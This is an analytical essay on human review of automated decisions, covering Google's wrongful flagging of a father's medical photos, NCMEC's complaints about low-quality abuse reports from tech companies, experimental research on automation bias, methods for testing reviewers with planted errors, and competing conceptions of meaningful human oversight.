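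Opening every file would be expensive for the companies. NCMEC received over 21.3 million reports in 2025, according to ThreatCluster. Spending 30 seconds on each report would take about 178,000 hours, or the work of roughly 107 full-time employees. If the average report contained ten files and each file took 30 seconds, the work would require more than 1,000 employees, and all of them would be doing very distressing work. Companies that don't open the files save money, but they pass some of the work on to detectives and judges.

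### A father's photos for the doctor

In February 2021 a father in San Francisco, whom The New York Times calls Mark, noticed that his toddler's penis was swollen. Mark took photos with his phone to track the problem. His wife then called a nurse, who asked them to send photos before a video appointment. The doctor prescribed antibiotics, which cleared the infection.

The phone had automatically copied the photos to Google's servers, where the classifier flagged them. A human reviewer agreed with the flag. Two days after taking the photos, Mark lost access to his Google account, including his email, contacts, family pictures and phone number. He filled in an appeal form and explained the infection. A few days later Google refused to restore the account and gave no further reason.

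Google also reported Mark, and the San Francisco police obtained a warrant for everything in his account. The investigator concluded that "no crime occurred", but couldn't reach Mark because his phone number and email address no longer worked. Mark learned of the investigation from a letter in December. He appealed again with the police report, and Google still refused.

Almost the same thing happened to Cassio, a father in Houston who had taken photos at a paediatrician's request. The police cleared him once he showed them his messages with the doctor's office. Google stood by both decisions. Neither father recovered his account, although one got some data back from the police, according to Pixel Envy's *From 2022, on Google’s Account Locking Practices*.

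### What the reviewer lacked

Mark had worked on a similar moderation tool and assumed that a person would soon correct the mistake. Google's process appeared sound, since it used human reviewers as well as the classifier and had consulted paediatricians so that the reviewers would recognise medical conditions in photos.

The reviewer was trying to work out from the picture why someone had taken it. Google later said its staff had seen no rash or redness. Mark had photographed a swelling, which a reviewer who isn't a doctor and has never seen the child could easily miss. The family's exchange with the doctor would have explained the photos immediately, but it may not have been in Mark's Google account, since his wife had sent the pictures from her iPhone.

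Google did look further, but only for more signs of abuse. It found a video from six months earlier of a young child in bed with an unclothed woman. Mark couldn't remember it but thought it was probably an innocent family moment with his wife and son. The EFF, a digital civil liberties group, objects that employees went through his entire collection of family photos. A search like that is bound to make some innocent parents look worse, because family albums contain many ambiguous pictures and few notes explaining them.

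The reviewer couldn't have asked Mark for an explanation before reporting him, because a real abuser would have taken the question as a warning and might have destroyed evidence or threatened the child. The user therefore has to give their account at the appeal, and Mark gave his within days. It's not publicly known whether the person who decided the appeal read it or tried to check it.

Reviewers also had little incentive to question the software. Clearing a real abuser could leave a child in danger, while a wrongful report does the company very little harm. Companies must report any "apparent" abuse material, which the Fourth Circuit takes to include debatable cases, and they face fines if they knowingly and wilfully fail to do so. A conscientious reviewer could well have concluded that the law required a report.

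That doesn't justify closing the account for good. The law required Google to report what looked like abuse, but Google chose to shut Mark out permanently, and it could have waited for the police before deciding. They had the whole account and more time, and could talk to the family. After they cleared him, a new reviewer should have started from their findings, but Google seems to have given those findings no weight.

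Dave Willner, who has worked on safety at several technology companies, offers the best defence of Google. In an article carried by the NZ Herald, he said that paedophiles sometimes collect and share pictures that parents took innocently, so an image's harmless origin doesn't show how someone is using it. An abuser could also invent a medical excuse. But a company can check a medical excuse against a doctor's message, and in this case Google also had a police report.

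Google disabled more than 270,000 accounts over abuse material in 2021. If one in a thousand of those closures was a mistake, 270 people were in Mark's position. *Google Changes Appeals Process for Suspected Child Abuse Images* (Tsai, 2023) notes that Google had changed its appeals process by the end of 2022. A mother in Colorado lost her account after her nine-year-old uploaded a video of himself dancing naked. She got it back after four months, but, like some of the people Meta wrongly banned, only after journalists contacted Google.

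### Reports that the police can't use

US investigators complain that automated reports are overwhelming them. Briefly's *Meta's AI sending 'junk' tips to DoJ, US child abuse investigators say* quotes one who described many of Meta's tips as "just kind of junk". Some tips described nothing criminal, and others lacked the images or messages that would have shown a crime.

NCMEC had similar complaints about eight companies that together sent 81% of the reports it received in 2025. Senator Chuck Grassley published the complaints in April 2026, in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026). The companies' replies followed in June. The table shows six of the eight companies, with the changes listed in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* (2026).

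| Company | Reports in 2025 | NCMEC's complaint | What the company changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Nearly 11 million | Poor quality in nearly 1.2 million reports on enticement and trafficking | Added context and fixed a fault that produced duplicates |
| TikTok | 3.6 million | Routinely reported material unrelated to child abuse | Sent far fewer unrelated reports |
| Amazon AI Services | 1.1 million | Police could act on none of them | Retracted false reports and introduced human review |
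| Snapchat | 752,000 | Police couldn't act on over 80% of those they gave feedback on | Added more chat history |
| xAI | 135,000 | Police originally couldn't act on over 90% | Resent past reports with user details |
| Grindr | 111,000 | Only 4% contained any location | Resent about 7,000 and promised 54,000 more |

Amazon's reports were the clearest case for human review. NCMEC linked them to material the company had detected in data for training AI. When people at Amazon later checked the reports, they found that 99.6% were false positives and 4,376 were real, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Holds Big Tech’s Feet to the Fire*. Checking all 1.1 million before sending them, at ten seconds each, would have taken about 3,100 hours, or a year's work for two employees. Amazon now has a person confirm what its software finds on the public web before sending a report.

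Human review wouldn't have helped with most of the reports from Grindr, the dating app. Even if an employee had confirmed every image, the police wouldn't have known where to find the suspect. Companies can fix that by having software attach the location data they already hold, which costs less than human review.

Meta (2026) told Grassley that NCMEC had left out important context. Meta had sent more than 2.6 million reports in the last quarter of 2025, and said it had made over 100 technical improvements since May 2024. It also blamed part of the high volume of reports on a coding error at NCMEC that had sent low-priority reports directly to police task forces. Correcting the error cut the number of reports without abuse images reaching the task forces by about 45%.

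Meta did accept one criticism from police, that its reports didn't explain why its age-estimation software had concluded that a self-declared adult was really a child. Without an explanation, police said, they couldn't persuade judges to let them request the user's records. Any human reviewer of a machine's output might make the same criticism. Meta now describes how the software works and includes at least 30 messages in reports based on text, in case the child mentions their age.

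In August 2026 NCMEC told Grassley that all eight companies had significantly improved their reporting. The committee's summary of its letter doesn't give the share of reports that police can now use.

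## How well human reviewers catch a machine's errors

Google's reviewer looked at the photos Mark had taken for the doctor and agreed with the classifier. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily, and researchers have found it in radiologists, pathologists and online workers. People also make the opposite mistake, known as algorithm aversion, when they overrule software that is better at the task than they are.

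### Does adding a person help?

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined the results of 420 papers in which people worked with generative AI. They report differences as Hedges' *g*, in standard deviations (0.2 is conventionally small and 0.5 medium). People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). But in the 171 comparisons that also measured the AI by itself, people with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone (*g* = −0.35). AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only small samples, so some of the figures may be wrong.

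*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), by the same three researchers, found the same pattern in 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023, mostly with older kinds of AI. The loss in those experiments was 0.23. The two estimates' margins of error overlap, so it isn't clear that newer models have made the loss bigger, but they haven't removed it.

In the 2024 analysis, people and AI together did better than either alone when people were better at the task than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). In one set of experiments, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake with 55% accuracy, the AI with 73%, and the two together with 69%. When identifying birds in photos, people scored 81%, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know better when to distrust the software.

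A fraud reviewer who can read the driver's messages and check for road closures is probably more like the people identifying birds. A reviewer who sees only the data behind the score may be more like the people guessing at hotel reviews, and could do more harm than good. But these results are averages over very different tasks. Accuracy also gives every error equal weight, though closing an honest driver's account may be much worse than leaving a dishonest driver's open.

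### Accepting wrong advice

Reviewers seem to do fairly well when they can check the machine's answer quickly. In Los Angeles, a creditor can win a debt case by default if the debtor doesn't respond, and court staff check up to 30,000 requests for these judgments a year. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, built an AI assistant that checks each legal requirement and quotes the passages it relied on. They tested it with 66 law students, some of whom worked without it. Students with the assistant were about 5 percentage points more accurate and worked 26% faster. They accepted some wrong recommendations on points that unaided students got right, but they caught most of the AI's mistakes.

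In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples before seeing an AI's estimate. Wrong advice led them to abandon a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments (about 7%), and correct advice led them to fix a mistake in 29. The rate at which they gave in to wrong advice was higher than 7%, because the 560 assessments include those in which the AI was right.

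In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues asked 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. The researchers had planted the errors. The workers caught 82% of the errors that looked like typing mistakes, about 77% of the figures taken from the wrong year or category, and only 31% of the errors that required them to understand the rules for what counts. Workers who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who liked it. A fraud reviewer might similarly notice a trip with an impossible date but miss that the software treats waiting in an airport queue as suspicious.

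*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which reviewers did much worse. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80% to 20%, and that of very experienced ones from 82% to 46%. The tumour experts had already made their own estimates, which may partly explain why they changed their minds so rarely.

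### Rejecting good advice

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct a discriminatory AI. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,411 HR and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, for either a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals earned more if they chose well. Some professionals worked alone, while others had advice from either a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality or a "generic" one that used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers told them which AI they had.

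The professionals followed the two AIs about equally, and neither very closely. Even when the AI's grades clearly favoured one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, according to the conference paper on the experiment, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Most would have earned more by always following the AI. Even this weak influence passed on the bias. Without AI, they favoured women. With the fair AI that preference disappeared, and with the generic AI they favoured men.

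The researchers had told the professionals about the discrimination, so they can't have missed it entirely. But the generic AI was also more accurate, at over 91% compared with about 85%, and the experiment rewarded good predictions, not fairness. In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests above their own view of what was fair. A platform that rewards its reviewers for speed or stopping fraud should expect similar behavior.

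Judges also overrule software often. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on risk scores in court, found no evidence that judges rely on them too much. In the first randomised field trial, judges followed the recommendations 70% of the time but made about as many errors as judges who didn't see them. Overrides can introduce a bias that the software didn't have. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) recounts that judges in Kentucky ignored recommendations of leniency more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones.

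### Two reviewers who each overturn 400 flags

An override rate reveals very little about how good reviewers are, though a company can cite frequent overrides as proof that they think for themselves. Suppose software flags 10,000 accounts for fraud, 400 of them wrongly, and two reviewers each check every account and overturn 400 flags. Both have an override rate of 4%, even if one corrected all 400 errors and the other corrected none.

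One reviewer picks the 400 accounts at random. Since 4% of the flagged accounts belong to honest drivers, about 16 of those picks do too. The other reviewer reads the files and clears 320 honest drivers.

| | Guesser | Careful reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Flags overturned | 400 | 400 |
| Override rate | 4% | 4% |
| Honest drivers rescued | about 16 | 320 |
| Honest drivers still locked out | about 384 | 80 |
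| Fraudsters let back in | about 384 | 80 |
| Correct decisions out of 10,000 | about 9,232 | 9,840 |

With no reviewer at all, 9,600 decisions would have been correct. The guesser therefore makes the results worse, and the careful reviewer improves them.

A reviewer who guesses wouldn't become more accurate by overriding more often. If they overturned 2,000 flags, their 20% override rate would look impressive, but they would reinstate only about 80 honest drivers, along with 1,920 fraudsters. If engineers improved the software so that it wrongly flagged only 100 accounts, a perfect reviewer's override rate would drop to 1%.

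Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges who set bail with the help of an algorithm. When they overrode it, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and most did no better than chance. According to the working-paper version, the other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. What seems to separate the two groups, according to *Man and machine*, is that the better judges were less likely to release people whose cases had aggravating circumstances, while the weaker ones jailed people for having an out-of-state address, which predicts little.

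### How to test a reviewer

Two other percentages distinguish the reviewers. The careful one overturns 80% of the wrong flags and 0.8% of the right ones, while the guesser overturns 4% of each because guessing doesn't depend on whether a flag is wrong. A platform can calculate these percentages only if it knows which flags were wrong.

A platform can test how well its reviewers catch errors by planting some, as the Dutch authority proposed, using disguised old cases in which it has already established the truth. It should plant correct flags too, because a reviewer who overturned every flag would otherwise get a perfect score.

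Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova studied a child-maltreatment hotline where a software glitch had shown staff incorrect risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, so reviewers can notice at least some errors in real work.

The results depend on which errors the platform plants. If they all resemble Beck's typing mistakes, reviewers will look much better than they are. Missing information may be especially hard to spot. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in psychology papers and gave them to AI reviewing tools. Every tool missed the same seven errors, and Litvak had made all seven by deleting something from the paper. In one trial described in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), 203 human scientific reviewers found about a third of ten major planted errors. A platform could draw its planted cases from past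 appeals, which show the mistakes its own software makes.

A platform can also ask for a blind second decision, in which another reviewer judges the case without seeing the score or the first reviewer's answer. An experienced colleague then settles any disagreement. In a random sample of 500 flagged accounts, only about 20 flags would be wrong, so a platform needs a fairly large sample to assess one person. Agreement doesn't prove that both reviewers are right, because both may make the same mistake if the file leaves out the road closure. Even the trained assistants who checked the Los Angeles court files against written guidelines disagreed about one of the requirements in 12% of cases.

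The Dutch authority recommends adding random unflagged cases to the review queue. These cases show whether reviewers assume that everyone in the queue is guilty. Suppose a platform adds 500 such accounts, of which 2%, or ten, belong to fraudsters. A reviewer who wants to close 200 of them is relying on their presence in the queue rather than on the evidence. The ten fraudulent accounts also show what the software misses. This works for fairly common problems like fraud, but not for very rare ones like violent threats.

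Appeals are the easiest way to test reviewers because the platform already has the results. But many wronged drivers never appeal, and a careless appeals team will uphold careless decisions. Assigning cases to reviewers at random, as some courts do with judges, makes the reviewers easier to compare. If the appeals team then overturns 30% of one reviewer's closures and 10% of another's, and both close about as many accounts, the first is probably doing worse work. Without random assignment, that reviewer might have had harder cases.

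### Which changes to the work help?

Making reviewers decide before they see the score has some experimental support. Buçinca and Malaya's *To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested this and two similar designs with 199 people. The designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did. But they also reduced reliance on correct advice, as *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) points out. Three designs of this kind failed in an experiment with 373 people on psychiatric patients' risk of violence, according to *AI Watchdog* (2026). People also tend to find the most effective versions frustrating. On a platform, deciding first will probably achieve little if the queue contains only flagged accounts, because reviewers then know that the software flagged an account before they open its file.

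The evidence for hiding the score altogether is somewhat better. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), seeing an AI's top two answers raised people's accuracy by 17 percentage points when the AI was right, but had no significant effect when it was wrong. People who worked on parts of the question without seeing the AI's answer didn't show this imbalance. Independent judgements also combine well. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses, in which people and AI together beat either alone because they made different errors.

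A platform could ask a reviewer whether a driver's trips look genuine, without showing the software's score, and send the case to a senior colleague if the reviewer and the software disagree. If they disagreed on 5% of 10,000 cases, the colleague would have 500 to review. But the first reviewer would lose the software's help in finding suspicious trips, unless the platform showed those trips without saying how suspicious they are.

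"Giving reasons" can mean that the software explains its output or that the reviewer explains the decision. The 2024 meta-analysis found no significant benefit from software's explanations, while the 2026 one found that people using AI improved more when its output came with an explanation. The results may differ partly because some explanations are easier to check than others. In five experiments with 731 people, summarised in *AI Watchdog*, explanations reduced reliance on wrong answers only when checking took less effort than solving the problem. A label such as "route deviation: high" would not meet that condition, but a map of the disputed detour probably would, as the court assistant's quotations did.

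Asking reviewers for reasons only when they override the software can discourage overrides, as it seems to have done at the Polish employment service. Beck and colleagues found a similar effect when they made some workers enter the correct figure whenever they rejected the AI's. Those workers let more errors through but rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy didn't suffer. The same pattern would still harm wrongly flagged drivers, because reviewers would overturn fewer of the mistaken flags.

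Giving reviewers more time helps, but not reliably. Time pressure didn't change how often the tumour experts gave in to wrong advice, though it made their final estimates less accurate. In Beck and colleagues' study, people who took longer caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures.

The evidence for lower quotas is mostly indirect. Law students working without AI had up to ten minutes per case, a checklist and 80 minutes of training, and they rejected 73% of the cases with defects serious enough to rule out a judgment. Los Angeles court staff average about four minutes per case. In a sample of 92 real requests, Worledge and colleagues found six with such defects, and the court had granted all six. The students' checklist may explain part of the difference, and six cases are very few, but the difference is hard to dismiss. Paying for accuracy may not make up for a lack of time.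 Beck and colleagues offered a bonus to the most accurate tenth of their workers and found no clear effect, although the bonus was only 75 pence.

None of these experiments tested rotating reviewers between tasks. Rotation might keep reviewers alert, and it gives moderators a break from distressing material, but it also takes them away from work they have learned to do well. In Virginia, the influence of risk scores on judges' sentences declined over time, which is a reason not to assume that reviewers always grow more dependent on software.

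### From the laboratory to a queue with quotas

Laboratory experiments usually contain far more machine errors than a real queue does. In the mammography experiment, 30% of the later suggestions were wrong, compared with one flag in 25 in the example above. Someone who has confirmed 24 correct flags in a row may not read the next file closely. Better software could make reviewers even less attentive. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* found that recruiters who worked with a lower-quality AI learned to use it better and improved their performance, especially the experienced ones.

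Participants in an experiment also risk little by disagreeing with the machine. Albright found that when an algorithm recommended leniency, bail judges made 30–40% more lenient decisions in borderline cases, probably because the recommendation protected them from blame. A fraud flag similarly protects a platform's reviewer from blame for closing an account, but not for reopening it. Judges who risk blame don't also have to worry about an hourly target, so their willingness to overrule software is weak evidence of what an outsourced moderator will do.

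Paid staff can work well with software under better conditions. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) analysed 58,765 candidate searches by recruiters at Jobindex, a Danish job portal. Recruiters who looked at the AI's suggestions and then searched for themselves produced lists that were fairer between men and women than those from the AI or recruiters alone. But they chose when to use the suggestions, so differences between the jobs may partly explain the result. They also viewed an average of about 106 CVs per job, and the system hid candidates' names and gender. They had more time and freedom to look further than a reviewer with 40 seconds and an approve button.

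Laboratory results therefore show what kinds of errors reviewers miss more reliably than how many they miss. A platform can measure how many its own reviewers miss by planting the same errors for two randomly chosen groups, one reviewing 90 cases an hour and the other 15. If the faster group catches 30% of the errors and the slower one 75%, the platform knows how many more errors against honest drivers go uncaught because of its quota. A regulator that has set no minimum review time can ask for these figures.

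## Four conceptions of meaningful intervention compared

Reviewers who catch every planted error are good at finding mistakes, but people disagree about whether finding mistakes is the reviewer's main job. Some want a person to take responsibility for each decision before it takes effect (prior review). Others want a person to listen when someone objects (review on request), to read the cases that software flags (alert-triggered review), or to keep the software accurate (system oversight). A platform could do one of these well and still fail by the standards of the other three.

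### Prior review: someone answers for each decision

Individual justice can support prior review regardless of error rates. It is the idea that each case deserves assessment on its own merits, without generalising from earlier cases. Binns (2022) defends it in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops* and argues that only human judgement can meaningfully serve it. Suppose a driver made a long detour to find a pharmacy for a passenger with asthma. The fraud rules don't allow for this, but a person can see at once that it matters. The driver could fairly complain about losing the account even if the software were right about 99.9% of detours.

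Automation can also change the question being decided. Solove and Matsumi (2024) object that automated decisions rely too much on what software can quantify. Instead of asking whether a driver cheated, a platform may ask whether the driver's route resembles the routes of drivers it caught before.

Lazcoz and de Hert (2022), in *Humans in the GDPR and AIA Governance of Automated and Algorithmic Systems*, emphasise responsibility. They go back to 1992, when the European Commission was preparing the directive that preceded the GDPR. The Commission feared that decision-makers would give too much weight to seemingly objective software and so abdicate their responsibilities. Lazcoz and de Hert conclude that a company must keep control of its decisions and be able to demonstrate how its reviewers help make them accurate, fair and lawful.

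The EU's Platform Work Directive adopts prior review for workers' accounts. The main weakness of prior review is automation bias. Solove and Matsumi concede that humans often review algorithmic output poorly.

Prior review may also do little to help the driver understand the decision. Lazcoz and de Hert note that the GDPR gives people no right to learn about the human in the loop or to contact them. One Amsterdam driver lost the right to an explanation after an interview with Uber, and others could lose it because their case was reviewed by someone they never met.

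### Review on request: the right to object

*The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) argues for an individual right to contest AI decisions, modeled on due process, the American constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. This right would supplement recent American proposals, which focus on rules set in advance and on governing whole systems.

The affected person often has information that neither the software nor the company has. Mark, the father whose photos Google's classifier flagged, knew about his son's infection. Since most people never complain, a company has time to spend half an hour on someone who does.

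Lazcoz and de Hert read the human intervention that Article 22 grants after an automated decision as serving the right to contest, because a person who wants to change a decision needs someone to persuade. On this view, a reviewer who can't consider new information is useless, however well they check the original file.

They also report two objections from Binns. First, contesting a decision takes time, confidence and sometimes money, so people who are already well off will do it more often. Second, nobody complains about a mistake in their own favour, so reviewers will see honest drivers whom the software blocked but not fraudsters whom it missed.

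Levesque (2024) uses the term "analog privilege" for a system in which software handles most people and a select few get human attention. The users who recovered their Meta or Google accounts only after a journalist called the company had a temporary version of that privilege. A platform can reduce the problem by making it easier to complain, but it will then receive more complaints and have less time for each.

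### Alert-triggered review: finding what nobody reports

Alert-triggered review seems to have no prominent academic defender. Its main supporters are companies that use it, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

There is still a good argument for it. The Florida sheriff's office couldn't complain about a threat it had never seen, and a child in an abuse image usually can't complain to the platform at all. Prior review doesn't help either, because there is no decision to review until something picks one conversation out of millions. Software can search the conversations, and a person can then judge whether the one it finds is part of a crime novel or a plan for a real crime.

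In alert-triggered review, the person depends entirely on what the software finds. Green (2021) discusses omission errors, in which people fail to act because an automated system gave them no alert. An employee who hears about a worrying user from a colleague might do nothing, assuming that the software would have flagged anything serious. Unlike the other three conceptions, alert-triggered review also requires the company to scan everyone's messages or photos, including those of the vast majority who have done nothing wrong.

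### System oversight: judging the software as a whole

Legal scholar Evelyn Douek argues in *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (2022) that correcting individual errors isn't enough, because important decisions happen long before anyone looks at a particular post. She thinks regulators wrongly imagine content moderation as something like a court, in which moderators apply rules to one post after another, and so conclude that users need better appeals.

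Suppose an engineer lowers a classifier's threshold and it removes another 100,000 posts a day. If 10% of the users complain, twenty reviewers who each work six productive hours a day and spend five minutes on each complaint can handle 1,440 of the 10,000 daily complaints. Someone who had questioned the new threshold would have achieved far more than the reviewers. Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, summarises Douek's advice as learning from administrative law instead of judicial process.

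Green reaches a similar position for different reasons, arguing that people usually can't provide the oversight policies expect of them, and that promising it makes flawed tools look acceptable. Agencies and software vendors can then avoid responsibility for the harm these tools cause.

Green therefore wants an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would have to review and approve that justification before the agency could use the algorithm. Green is writing about governments. A ride-hailing company has no voters, but a regulator or a drivers' union could examine the same evidence. Green has also applied the doubts about reviewers to platforms. According to Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), Green said that the people who oversee Gmail account bans have many cases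 and a tight schedule.

System oversight does little for a driver who is locked out, because the platform may halve its error rate over the next year and still leave the driver's account closed. Kate Klonick, another legal scholar, also objects to the way Douek divides the subject. Klonick argues in *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men* (2023) that calling some things "systemic" and others not doesn't amount to systems thinking, which covers "both the ocean and the wave" and so includes individual appeals.

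Green's warning applies to audits as much as to reviewers. A company can sign off a yearly report on its software as carelessly as an employee can click "approve", and the report may reassure more people than the click would.

### Would accurate software be better than a human?

In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Aziz Huq (2020) doubts that people should have that right. He first observes that no decision is purely automated, because people design the software, label its training data and maintain it. Every decision would therefore already satisfy a right to *some* human involvement, so the right has to mean that a person exercises judgement after the software has classified someone.

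Huq then finds that neither accuracy nor transparency justifies insisting on a human at that moment. Software often makes fewer errors at tasks that both can do, and human minds are also hard to inspect. Dignity may even be a reason to prefer the machine, because a powerful stranger who judges someone in a few seconds, and may simply dislike them, can humiliate them more than an impersonal calculation would.

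Huq would usually prefer a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision". In statistics, a fraud score is well calibrated if about 90% of drivers with a score of 90% are committing fraud. Huq's version also includes due process, privacy and equality. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* treats this as a right to better decisions by humans or machines, and suggests that people may one day demand that AI decide.

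Even perfect calibration doesn't resolve Binns's objection. If a platform closes the accounts of 1,000 drivers who each have a perfectly calibrated fraud score of 90%, about 100 honest drivers lose their income even though the software worked as it should. An honest driver who has dashcam footage of a closed road, for example, wants a person to watch it.

Huq illustrates this with a story from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. An automated background check wrongly flagged an Arkansas woman, Catherine Taylor, who was then refused federal housing assistance. The mistake was discovered only because "one conscientious human being" looked into the result. Better software might have avoided the mistake, but Taylor needed housing before such software existed.

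The reviewer might not have to be human for much longer. AI models can already read a driver's explanation and compare it with road data, and they do so without getting tired. This weakens the argument that only people can consider new evidence. It weakens Lazcoz and de Hert's argument less, because a model can't take responsibility for the company's decision.

The limits Huq sets also narrow the disagreement. Huq would not let machines make ethical or morally charged judgements, or decide matters with no good measurable outcome to predict. Software can measure the length of a detour, but calling it fraud means deciding that the driver was dishonest. Huq is also writing about decisions by the state. A platform saves money by reviewing fewer cases, so its drivers have an extra reason to want more than the company's assurance that the software is accurate.

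### The human who takes the blame

Madeleine Clare Elish, a researcher who studied high-profile accidents with automated systems, worries about the person inside the process, who can get the blame for a system they barely controlled (*Moral Crumple Zones*, 2019). Whereas a car's crumple zone protects the driver in a crash, a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the expense of the nearest human operator, according to EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers in industry.

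The fraud reviewer who has 40 seconds per case, a score and an approve button fits this description. If an honest driver sues, the company's records will show who clicked the button, but may not show who set the target of 90 cases an hour.

The public usually doesn't blame a platform's individual reviewers. The Dutch authority fined Uber, not the employees in Kraków, and hardly anyone knows who reviewed Mark's photos. Elish's point applies more strongly inside the company, where a manager can discipline a reviewer for a mistake that the quota made likely. Even when nobody blames the reviewer, having one can protect the software from scrutiny, since people tend to stop asking questions once the company says its staff checked the decision.

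This is an argument against holding reviewers responsible for decisions they don't control. A company can fix that by giving reviewers the time and power to decide properly, which the Platform Work Directive's protection for staff who override software helps with. Or it can stop presenting the decisions as theirs. It could instead name the manager who chose the quota and the threshold as the person responsible for the resulting errors.

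### Tracking and tracing in a review queue

Philosophers have a more exact account of control, though they wrote it for weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) agree with critics that a human presence isn't enough, for instance if the human is "merely pushing a button in a reflex when a light goes on". They propose two conditions, tracking and tracing.

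Under the tracking condition, people and software together must respond to the relevant facts and human moral reasons. The test is what would have happened if the facts had been different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mention an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies perfectly. It had learned to detect snow, because most of the wolf photos had snow, and would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

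For a fraud queue, tracking requires roughly two things:

- If the driver had cheated, the queue would close the account.
- If the driver had not cheated, the queue would leave the account open.

Both conditions must hold in a reasonably wide range of circumstances, including closed roads, sick passengers and faulty GPS. Suppose 96% of flagged drivers are guilty and the reviewers confirm every flag. The reviewers are right 96% of the time, but their review fails the second condition completely because they never clear an honest driver.

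The platform can test this by planting false flags. It takes a file that looks like fraud, changes the fact that matters, and checks whether the result changes.

Under the tracing condition, at least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand what it can do and how it affects people. The same person must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how this can fail when programmers know a weapon's limits but think the commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon.

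The same thing could easily happen at a platform. Its engineers might know that 4% of fraud flags are wrong and assume reviewers catch them. The reviewers might expect to take the blame for mistakes but believe the software hardly makes any, so nobody is in control even if everyone does their job conscientiously.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also think operators should check whether a system lets them do what they ought to do, as a pilot relies on preflight checks. Designers must make that possible. A reviewer who never has time to fill in the override form has found that the system doesn't let them do their job. If they report this and nothing changes, responsibility traces back to whoever designed the form or set the quota. This is a good reply to Elish if the company keeps a record of the report.

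However, the theory doesn't require anyone to decide individual cases, since designers or lawmakers can exercise the control. A very good automated system could therefore pass both of the theory's tests and still break the Platform Work Directive. The theory also doesn't specify whose reasons count or how much responsiveness is enough. *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) tries to resolve an ambiguity in the theory so that designers can apply it more easily.

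A person or company can be in control of a system and still use it to do wrong. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a commander who knowingly uses an unsuitable weapon for an unlawful attack is in control of the weapon. A platform that knowingly closed 100 honest drivers' accounts a month to save on wages could be in control too. It would then be clearly responsible, which is useful to a court, but the drivers' accounts would still be closed.

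### The cases side by side

The four conceptions overlap in practice. Uber's fraud process, for instance, combined alerts with review of permanent closures before they took effect. The table therefore compares what people did, or what the rules require of them.

| Case | When the human acts | What the human can see | What the human can change | Who pays for delay or error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber's fraud checks, as Uber described them | After a temporary block, before permanent closure | The fraud signal and other facts, but often not the driver's side | Whether the account stays closed | The driver, who can't work |
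| EU Platform Work Directive, account decisions | Before any restriction | Not specified | The whole decision | The platform pays for staff and for fraud that continues; the worker pays for a wrong closure |
| Australia's deactivation code | After a notice, and sometimes after a suspension | The worker's reply | Whether access ends | A suspended worker, unless the tribunal orders back pay |
| Complaints under the Digital Services Act | After the removal or ban | The post, and the user's explanation if the form allows one | Whether the post or account returns | The user |
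| OpenAI's safety alerts | After a flag, before a police report | The flagged messages and the surrounding conversation | Whether to ban or report the user, but not what the software misses | A wrongly reported user, or the victims of a missed threat |
| Google's review of Mark's photos | After a flag, before the report | The photos and other files, but not the doctor's explanation | Whether to report and to close the account | The parent, or a child whose abuse goes unnoticed |
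| System evaluations under the EU directive | At least every two years | Patterns across many decisions | The software and future decisions | Workers whom it harms in the meantime |

Regulators' definitions of "meaningful" deal mostly with the three middle columns and largely leave out the last. But the last column probably has a strong effect on the others, because a platform that has to pay cleared drivers for lost hours has a reason to hire enough reviewers.

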